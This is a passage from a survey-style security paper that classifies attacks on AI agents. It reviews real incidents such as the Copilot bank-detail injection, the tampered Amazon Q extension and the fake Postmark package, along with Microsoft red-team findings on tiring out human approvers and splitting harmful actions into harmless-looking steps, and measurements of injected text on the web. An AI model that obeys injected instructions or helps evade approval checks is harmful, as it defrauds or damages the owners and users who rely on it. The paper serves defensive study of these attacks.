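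In August 2024, researchers at the company Zenity attacked Copilot by sending an organisation an email containing false bank details for a supplier. The email also contained instructions for Copilot to use only that email as a source and to present it as a normal search result. An employee who asked Copilot where to send a payment would have received the attacker's account number. The false details would have caused the loss, while the injected instructions stopped Copilot from using other sources. The researchers knew something about Copilot's internals, because the email referred to one of its search functions by name.

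**Training data contamination.** Someone uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a site where security companies share samples. Several companies began to classify the copies as ransomware even though most would not run. MITRE treats this as poisoning of malware detectors' training data, but the uploader's identity and purpose are unknown. An older example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016, a group of users taught it abusive language, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

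Neither system was an agent in the present sense, and ATLAS lists no real attack in which contaminated training data turned a modern agent against its owner. It does include a finding by researchers that, for each of ten popular datasets, enough of the web domains supplying the data were for sale that a buyer could have poisoned it.

**Decision rule poisoning.** Amazon Q is an AI programming assistant available as an extension for a popular code editor. On 13 July 2025, an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add code to the extension. The code was meant to start an Amazon Q agent with orders to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and with permission to use every tool without asking, but a syntax error kept it from running. Amazon included the code in a release on 17 July, acknowledged the problem on 23 July and had replaced the release by 25 July.

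The attacker chose both the agent's instructions, s, and its approval rule, r. This fits decision rule poisoning only loosely, because the code would have launched a new agent under the attacker's rules instead of changing the rules of a running agent. The OpenClaw case fits better because only r changed, not the model or its data. A researcher showed that if a user of this open-source agent clicked on a malicious link, an attacker could steal an access token and change the agent's settings so that it no longer asked for confirmation. The doctored rules files that Pillar Security demonstrated against the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot resemble the tampered instruction file that NVIDIA tested.

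### The attack that deceived no model

Of the three real attacks on agents or similar tools in ATLAS, only the one involving Postmark is known to have succeeded. Postmark is a service for sending business email. An unknown attacker published a software package under Postmark's name that let AI agents send email through the service. The first versions worked properly. After the package passed 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released a new version that secretly copied every email to the attacker's address.

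This attack has no row in the four-class table. The owner's instructions, the data, the model's parameters and the decision rule were all intact, and the agent chose the right action. The tool then carried out a different one:

a = r(f_θ(s, x)), but the tool executes a′ ≠ a

Decision rule poisoning covers the tool only if the term is stretched to include whatever helps turn a decision into an effect. Restoring the original rule would not have stopped the copying, and the agent's request log would have looked normal. To detect the copying, an owner would have had to inspect the package or compare the emails sent with those requested. The four classes cover ways to corrupt an agent's choice of action, so a defender who uses them as a checklist also needs to check the tools that carry out the choice.

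### A year of exercises at Microsoft

Microsoft's red team published a list of ways in which agents fail in April 2025, based largely on interviews and predictions. It revised the list in June 2026 after twelve months of attacking deployed agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes seven additions, most of which fit the four classes:

| Addition | What happens | Class |
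|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, tool or prompt template brings in malicious instructions | Decision rule poisoning if the owner adopted the component as a rule, otherwise prompt injection |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent | Prompt injection |
| Visual attack on computer-use agents | Hidden text or images on a screen instruct an agent that operates it | Prompt injection |
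| Session context contamination | Material added early in a session biases later steps | Input data poisoning or prompt injection |
| Plugin abuse | A tool's description or server gives the agent orders | Mostly prompt injection |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims permissions it doesn't have | No neat fit |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | An agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | None |

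Inter-agent trust escalation involves at least two agents, while the formula describes one. Suppose the invoice company has one agent that reads bills and another that pays them. An attacker who has taken over the first can make it tell the second that the finance director approved a payment. The paying agent then receives false data about the source of a message, much like the forged senders that Choi and colleagues tested. This message is also the second stage of an attack on the company that may have begun as a prompt injection. Microsoft recommends that agents prove their identity cryptographically instead of stating it.

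Capability disclosure changes κ, the attacker's knowledge, without corrupting any part of the agent. Microsoft writes that it turns black-box probing into a white-box attack, but under the stricter definition used here the attacker becomes grey-box, because the training data and parameters remain secret. The red team often got the information it wanted by asking the agent, and many of its most damaging attacks depended on that information. An attacker who only asks and listens is passive in Shirey's sense, so this addition is a practical example of passive observation, which the four classes leave out.

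Getting past the person who is supposed to approve an agent's actions was the weakness the red team exploited most consistently, and it was already on the 2025 list. The testers wore reviewers down with repeated requests, took advantage of systems that did not always ask for approval, and divided harmful actions into steps that each looked harmless. In the invoice example, the clerk is part of the decision rule r, so an attacker who sends the clerk hundreds of approval requests makes the rule much less effective without editing it. Microsoft suggests writing each request from the tool call itself, because an agent under attack may describe its action misleadingly.

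Prompt injection through outside content was the red team's most reliable way into a system. The testers often used it to plant instructions in an agent's memory. Some attacks began with an outside document and ended in data theft without any human action after the agent had started.

These findings are useful evidence because the agents were in use and the testers could attack whole systems. But Microsoft describes how often each failure occurred only in words such as "high" and does not give the number of exercises or the success rates. The findings show which methods worked for skilled testers, but not how often criminals use them.

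Microsoft also reports evidence of real attacks. After OpenClaw appeared in January 2026, investigators found 336 malicious plugins in its marketplace, including password stealers disguised as trading bots. A plugin that steals passwords with ordinary code is conventional malware, but one that gives the agent malicious instructions belongs in the table. ATLAS describes a researcher who published a harmless version of the second type in the same marketplace. Sixteen users downloaded and ran it within eight hours.

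### Injected text on the public web

Researchers can also look for attacks directly, by searching the web for text that gives orders to AI systems. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,400 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. They sorted the injections by apparent purpose, and some had more than one:

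| Purpose | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading an AI system's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing information | 13 | 10 |

Website operators placed about 80% of the injections on their own sites, usually to interfere with programs that collect their content rather than to rob an agent's owner. A typical injection tells an AI system to produce nonsense, or to include a certain word in its reply so that the site can recognise a bot. Visitors added only 1.4%, for example in comments. All of this text still belongs under prompt injection in the table, because the class describes what the text does to the agent, whatever its author's motive.

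A small minority of the injections were harmful. Besides the 13 attempts at theft, 157 injections contained destructive commands, such as orders to delete files or databases. Another 48 promoted a job candidate, like the hidden instruction in a CV that David C described.

Many of these texts would never reach an agent, because about half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and that a browser doesn't display. To see what the rest might do, Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections on 13 models that were told to summarise the pages, which were supplied in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when software had reduced the page to plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was hidden. It was 0.2% for the complete server response, but 25.8% of those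 runs produced an error, often because the input was too long. In six runs, a model warned of the injection but still followed it.

This rate is far below the success rates in laboratory tests such as DTap, partly because most of the web injections were crude. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the web injections. The models also had no tools, so the experiment could not test whether an agent would carry out a destructive command.

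Google published a similar search in April 2026. It searched an archive of two to three billion pages a month for common injection phrases, had its Gemini model judge the results and then checked them by hand. It found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses and messages to keep AI systems away. The few attempts at theft or destruction were unsophisticated and did not use the stronger methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts. If the initial number was small, the increase could be only a few dozen pages.

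Both searches found that theft is rare on public pages, but they are not independent. Both relied heavily on Common Crawl, which skips pages that require a login and most social media. Both began with lists of known phrases, so they would miss an instruction worded as an ordinary request, as in EchoLeak. Neither covered private email, where an attacker would probably target a particular company. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound.

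Injections can stay online for a long time. Of the affected pages that Khodayari and colleagues could find in an archive from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. The researchers started from pages where the text was still present and could not count injections that had already been removed, so the figure does not show what share of all injections last a year.

### Propaganda for machines to read

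The two web searches looked for commands, not false claims. Propaganda networks have a reason to publish false claims for AI systems to pick up, because the systems may repeat them to people who would never visit the original site. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that republish large numbers of articles in many languages but attract few human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots often repeated the network's false claims. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review* that chatbots did so much less often, and mainly on subjects that better sources had barely covered.

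If the network aims to reach AI systems, this is a real attack, and it could fall into either of two categories. It is input data poisoning if a chatbot finds an article through a web search and repeats it, and training data contamination if a developer collected the article for training. A false answer alone doesn't show which happened, although a citation suggests search. The network's large output doesn't prove that it targets AI systems, since the articles could also be meant to raise the sites' rank in ordinary search engines.

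The commercial equivalent is easier to identify because some of the people behind it address AI systems openly. The 1,521 promotional injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were aimed mainly at AI search tools. A company that publishes false praise of itself without addressing AI systems has the same purpose, but neither search would have counted it.

### What case reports cannot show

Case reports leave out attacks that failed unnoticed. If a model ignores a malicious email, the recipient may never know that the email was malicious. Case reports therefore cannot show how often attacks succeed. They also cannot show whether an increase in reports comes from more attacks or from more people looking for them.

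Victims usually choose what to disclose, and a company that has lost money or data has reasons to say little. Developers of AI tools also disagree about what counts as a flaw. When Pillar Security reported its attack using doctored rules files, Cursor replied that the risk was the user's responsibility, while GitHub added a warning about hidden text. Security companies have an incentive to publicize attacks, because an alarming discovery can help them sell protection. Aim Security, for example, developed a product to block the type of attack it had identified in EchoLeak.

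Some classes of attack are also easier to recognise than others. Prompt injection leaves suspicious text in an inbox or on a page. Decision rule poisoning, such as an edited threshold, may show up in a change log. Input data poisoning leaves a payment that looks like ordinary fraud, and the victim may report it without mentioning that an AI agent approved it. A backdoor planted through training data may go unnoticed even after its trigger appears, because the owner may mistake the result for a random error.

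A shortage of reports is therefore weak evidence that contamination is rare. Suppose attackers had contaminated 20 models, and each case had a 2% chance of being noticed and made public. The chance of no reports would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If they had contaminated none, it would be 100%. Having no reports would then be only 1.5 times as likely with no attacks as with 20.

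## Surveys of the research and competing classifications

Incident reports are too few and too selective to show how often each class of attack occurs. Published research covers many more attacks, and several surveys have counted them, but the counts reflect what researchers chose to study. The surveys also classify attacks differently from the four-class table, and an attack that clearly fits one scheme may not fit another at all.

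### Attacker access in 77 papers

*A Survey on Agentic Security* includes 86 papers about threats to agents, and 77 of them state what access the attacker has to the model:

| Attacker's access to the model | Share of papers | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Can send inputs and see outputs (black box) | 51.9% | 40 |
| None | 27.3% | 21 |
| Full access (white box) | 15.6% | 12 |
| Partial access (grey box) | 5.2% | 4 |

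An attacker with no access cannot query the model. In one such attack, ToolHijacker, the attacker only publishes a description of a malicious tool and waits for an agent to select the tool. The attack succeeded up to 96.7% of the time against GPT-4o. The four-class table would treat the first two groups as black-box attackers, and together they account for 61 of the 77 papers. This fits the table, which lists prompt injection, input data poisoning and training data contamination as needing no inside knowledge. But the survey does not break its figures down by these classes, so it can't be used to confirm each entry.

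The survey warns that black-box attacks are also the most convenient to study, because they need no model weights, training runs or special equipment. Suppose half of all workable attacks were black-box, and researchers tested 80% of those but only 20% of the rest. Black-box attacks would then make up 80% of the published ones. The counts therefore measure research activity, not how often criminals use each kind of access. They do show that attackers can compromise agents without inside knowledge, because one successful attack is enough to prove it.

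Convenience probably also affects which targets researchers choose. Of the 74 papers that describe how the attack reaches the agent, 56.8% cover attacks through the user's request or the system prompt, which researchers can test without building any tools or memory. Only five papers cover attacks on the messages between agents.

Success rates from different papers are also hard to combine, because researchers define success differently. In WASP, a test of web agents, injections diverted the agent in up to 85.7% of cases, but attackers fully achieved their goal in only 16.7%. Two other papers report the same average success rate, 84.30%, but for different events.

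In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a review of attacks on robots, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) also point out that a heavily studied target is not necessarily the most dangerous one in use. Half of their 58 attack records involve cameras and other sensors, while only two directly involve an agent's context or memory.

### What practitioners reported in 2023

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) checks researchers' assumptions by surveying 271 industrial practitioners. It first lists what an attacker must know and be able to change in each of six well-studied attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion (altering an input so that a finished model misjudges it), model stealing, and two ways of inferring facts about training data. Practitioners then answered an anonymous questionnaire about one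 of their own projects, including whether outsiders could reach its training data, inputs, outputs or model. An attack counted as possible in a project if the access there matched the attack's requirements.

All six attacks were possible in some projects, but researchers had often overestimated attackers' access. In academic studies, attackers could typically alter an unrealistic share of the training data, or send a model more queries than a company would allow. In practice, companies generally let outsiders both query a model and see its outputs, or gave them no access at all.

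Later work weakens the finding about training data. Grosse et al. gave the example of a company where an attacker could reach 1% of the data, which was too little for most academic attacks at the time. Boisvert et al. and Souly et al. have since planted backdoors with that share or far less. An attacker still needs a way to insert the poisoned examples, but access to a small share of the data is now more useful.

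The survey also provides little information about today's agents. Its respondents were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through LinkedIn, Twitter and Slack groups, and the researchers excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. The same rule today would exclude many companies that build agents on another developer's model. The questions were about access that companies knowingly give, so the true exposure may be larger. A survey of agent owners would also need to cover who can write to an agent's memory, tool descriptions and rules files.

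### Where the attacker stands

Kim and colleagues classify attackers by the access they have when the attack runs. An external attacker can change only outside material that the agent may read, a user-level attacker can add to the agent's instructions, and an internal attacker can reach components such as the model or the memory. Someone who perfects an injection on their own copy of a model and then plants it on a web page is therefore still an external attacker.

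This scheme helps an owner decide which people to guard against, but it handles backdoors awkwardly. Kim and colleagues list model poisoning under internal attackers, whom they consider the most dangerous but the least practical. However, a stranger can also poison a model without getting inside the system, by posting bad examples on a public page for developers to collect.

### Which layer, and how long until the harm

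Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent into seven layers: the model itself, its reasoning and planning, memory, tools, coordination with other agents, the outside supply of packages and models, and governance, which includes logs and oversight. A second scale measures the time between planting an attack and the resulting harm:

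- **Immediate:** both happen in a single call to the model.
- **Within a session:** the attack waits for a later step of the same job.
- **Across sessions:** the agent saves something harmful to memory and uses it in a later job.
- **Outside the session structure:** a backdoor waits in the model for its trigger, or behaviour drifts gradually without any single planted item.

This scale measures how long the danger lasts, while the stage axis of the four-class table records when the attacker acts. The difference affects detection because, in an attack across sessions, the attacker plants the content through what looks like an ordinary write to memory, and the harm begins with an ordinary read in a later session. No single session's log contains both.

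Chu argues that lists of attack types can lead defenders to the wrong part of the system. An older list of risks for language-model applications, by the security non-profit OWASP, puts both the fake Postmark package and a flaw in GitHub Copilot under "insecure plugin design". Defending against the fake package requires checking where packages come from, while defending against the Copilot flaw requires limiting what a tool's output can do.

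The paper also offers a proof that a defence for one layer cannot protect another. If a detector d reads data from only one layer, and the attack changes data only in a different layer, d receives the same data with or without the attack:

P(d raises an alarm | attack) = P(d raises an alarm | no attack)

This claim is correct but follows almost directly from its assumptions. Real attacks often cross layers, as the paper's three example chains do. For instance, an instruction saved in memory later returns to the model's input, where a filter may catch it. A defence also doesn't have to cover the whole chain, since breaking one link is enough. If an attack must pass three independent controls that each stop half of attempts, only one attempt in eight gets through.

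Chu sorted 116 papers into 28 cells, one for each combination of seven layers and four time classes. Some papers went into several cells, for a total of 144 placements. The six cells for the two slowest time classes in the last three layers received nine placements, compared with about 31 if placements had been spread evenly. Chu considers these neglected attacks the most severe, but one of the three examples given, corrupted long-term memory, falls outside those three layers. One person did all the sorting, so the exact counts are uncertain.

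### What the attacker corrupts

The four classes sort attacks by the object that the attacker corrupts. This is useful because, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, the word "poisoning" alone gives a defender too little information. The poisoned object could be training data, a document collection, a tool description, a memory or even a monitoring log. Their own scheme follows a system through eight stages, from collecting data to maintaining the finished product, and separates several things that the four-class table combines, such as the data for initial training and the data for later alignment.

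*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* resembles the three-axis table more closely. It sorts attacks by entry point, phase and the attacker's knowledge. The first two largely coincide, because the data-based attacks it defines always happen during learning and the prompt-based ones always happen afterwards. It counts both injected instructions and false facts as prompt-based, so it does not separate the two, although the difference between them mattered most in the tests of trading agents.

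### Several labels for one attack

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, give each of 32 families of threats four sets of labels. They write a threat as

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

where S is the part of the system affected, B the boundary through which the attack enters or spreads, P the security property it violates, and A the kinds of agent system in which researchers have tested it.

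Two studies of agent teams illustrate why a classification should record more than the boundary an attack crosses. In AiTM, the attacker rewrites messages between agents to change their behaviour. MAMA tests whether one agent can extract personal information from the others. Both attacks cross the boundary between agents, but teams arranged in a chain were especially vulnerable to AiTM and leaked relatively little in MAMA. A scheme that recorded only the boundary would group the two attacks together, and their results would seem contradictory.

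The scheme leaves out time and the order of events. Baek and colleagues also found that the evidence behind it is uneven: of the 22 experimental studies they examined in detail, 16 tested single agents and only six tested teams.

### OWASP's list for agents

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. It is meant as a list of priorities for people who build and run agents. The ten risks are:

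1. agent goal hijacking
2. tool misuse
3. identity and privilege abuse
4. supply chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
6. memory and context poisoning
7. insecure communication between agents
8. cascading failures
9. exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. rogue agents

The list mixes methods, such as goal hijacking, with consequences, such as cascading failures, so a single attack can match several entries. This is harmless in a checklist but makes the list a poor basis for counting attacks. The list also covers two problems that the four-class table omits. Its entry on supply chain vulnerabilities covers the fake Postmark package, and its entry on insecure communication covers a compromised agent that sends false information to other agents. An edited payment threshold has no entry of its own and would fit best under privilege abuse.

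### The same four attacks under three schemes

Four attacks on the invoice agent show how the schemes differ in practice:

- **A planted web page.** A supplier's site contains an order to pay a bill, and the agent obeys it on reading the page.
- **A poisoned training trace.** The attacker hides an order in a tool's reply. A teacher model obeys it, and the developer trains the invoice agent on the recording.
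- **A false memory.** Several companies share the agent. One user tells it that a supplier's bank account has changed, and the agent saves the claim and later relies on it when working for someone else.
- **An edited threshold.** An employee lowers the threshold for payment from 95% to 25%.

| Attack | Three-axis table | Position (Kim and colleagues) | Layer and delay (Chu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted web page | Prompt injection; black box; deployment; active | External | Tools; immediate or within a session |
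| Poisoned training trace | Training data contamination; black box; data gathering; active | Internal as model poisoning, though the attacker is outside | Model; outside the session structure |
| False memory | Input data poisoning; black box; deployment; active | User-level, though memory poisoning is listed as internal | Memory; across sessions |
| Edited threshold | Decision rule poisoning; grey box; deployment; active | Internal | No clear place |

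The three-axis table separates the four attacks mainly by class. The other columns vary little, since three of the attacks need no inside knowledge, three happen at deployment and all four are active. The web page and the false memory are identical on these axes, but deleting the page normally ends that attack, while the false memory continues to have an effect until someone finds and removes it.

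The attacker's position separates those two attacks. Anyone can publish a page, but only a user can type a claim into the agent, and the owner can check who the users are. Under a literal reading of Kim and colleagues' list, however, the training trace and the edited threshold both count as internal, even though they need quite different defences. The first requires a record of where the training data came from, and the other requires a second person to approve changes.

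Chu's scheme gives the clearest account of the first three attacks but has no good place for the threshold. Its cross-session class requires a write to memory, and its slowest class covers payloads in a model or its training data, or gradual drift. The threshold is a number in a settings file, so it fits neither class. Governance is the closest layer because it includes enforcing policy. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang deal with this case better. They include insiders who make unsafe policy changes in their list of attackers, and they recommend separating duties, requiring approval and keeping audit logs.

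### Settling attacks that cross classes

A scheme needs a rule for attacks that fit more than one category. Liu and colleagues classify an attack by the first point at which the attacker acts directly on the system. They write an attack as

𝒜 = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩

where B₀ is that first point, M the method, P the path by which the attack spreads and E the final effect. If a robot correctly reads a malicious sign and obeys it, B₀ is the physical scene. If the attacker distorts the camera image, B₀ is the sensor, even if the robot ends up making the same movement.

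For difficult cases, they provide twelve questions in a fixed order, and the first "yes" decides the main category. The poisoned trace gets its first "yes" at question one, on training and the supply of models. The web page gets its first at question three, on retrieved documents and tool results, and the edited threshold at question eight, on goals, plans and high-level policy.

The classification of the false memory depends on which session the analyst starts from. The false memory arrived as a user's message in the attacker's session, which is question two, but came from memory in the victim's session, which is question three. The training trace has a similar problem, because the teacher received a malicious tool result while the student received bad training data. An investigator therefore has to choose the victim and the session before asking the questions.

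A shorter list in the same style would work for the four-class table:

1. Did the attacker corrupt examples from which this agent's model learned? If so, it is training data contamination.
2. Did the attacker change a reward, threshold, permission or file that the owner had designated as the agent's rules? If so, it is decision rule poisoning.
3. Did text in the input order the agent to do something outside its instructions, and did the agent obey? If so, it is prompt injection.
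4. Did the agent rely on false or slanted data in its input? If so, it is input data poisoning.
5. If every answer is no, the attack falls outside the table, and the investigator should check the tools and whether someone was only observing.

Zenity's attack on Copilot, which combined false bank details with an instruction to use no other source, stops at question three. The fake Postmark package reaches question five. The order of the questions is a convention, and swapping questions three and four would change the Copilot attack's main label to input data poisoning. A shared order is useful because two people who follow it should give an attack the same main label.

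One label is not enough to guide a repair. If Copilot's owner blocked the order but left the false details in place, an employee might still receive the wrong account number. The investigator should therefore answer every question, using the first "yes" for counting and the others to decide what to fix.

### The case for a small table

A team can go through four classes in one meeting, which would be difficult with 32 families of threats or 28 cells. A small table also makes gaps in a security test easy to see. For example, an owner who entered the *ConfGuard* results would find the row for decision rule poisoning empty. Entering the results from *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* would show, in the knowledge column, that nobody had tested its judges against a white-box attacker.

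### The case against it

The strongest objection to the four-class table is that it puts an instruction saved in memory in the same row as an injection that works once and disappears. If a saved instruction takes effect in 10% of later tasks, which is within the range Yang and colleagues found, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one failure in the next 20 tasks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

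The table also obscures attacks that happen in several steps. Suppose instructions on a web page cause a bill-reading agent to save a new bank account number for a supplier, and that agent later passes the number to a second agent, which makes the payment. An analyst who records only "prompt injection" may delete the page and leave the account number in memory. To avoid this, the analyst can record each step, which here means prompt injection of the first agent, a false entry in its memory, and then input data poisoning of the second. Persistence can be recorded too, in an extra column for how long an attack lasts and what removes it. Both additions make the table slower to use.

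Slow attacks have also been missing from benchmarks. Chu, whose survey runs to April 2026, found no benchmark that measured attacks across sessions or backdoors that stay dormant until triggered. *MemoryDojo* has since begun to measure attacks across sessions.
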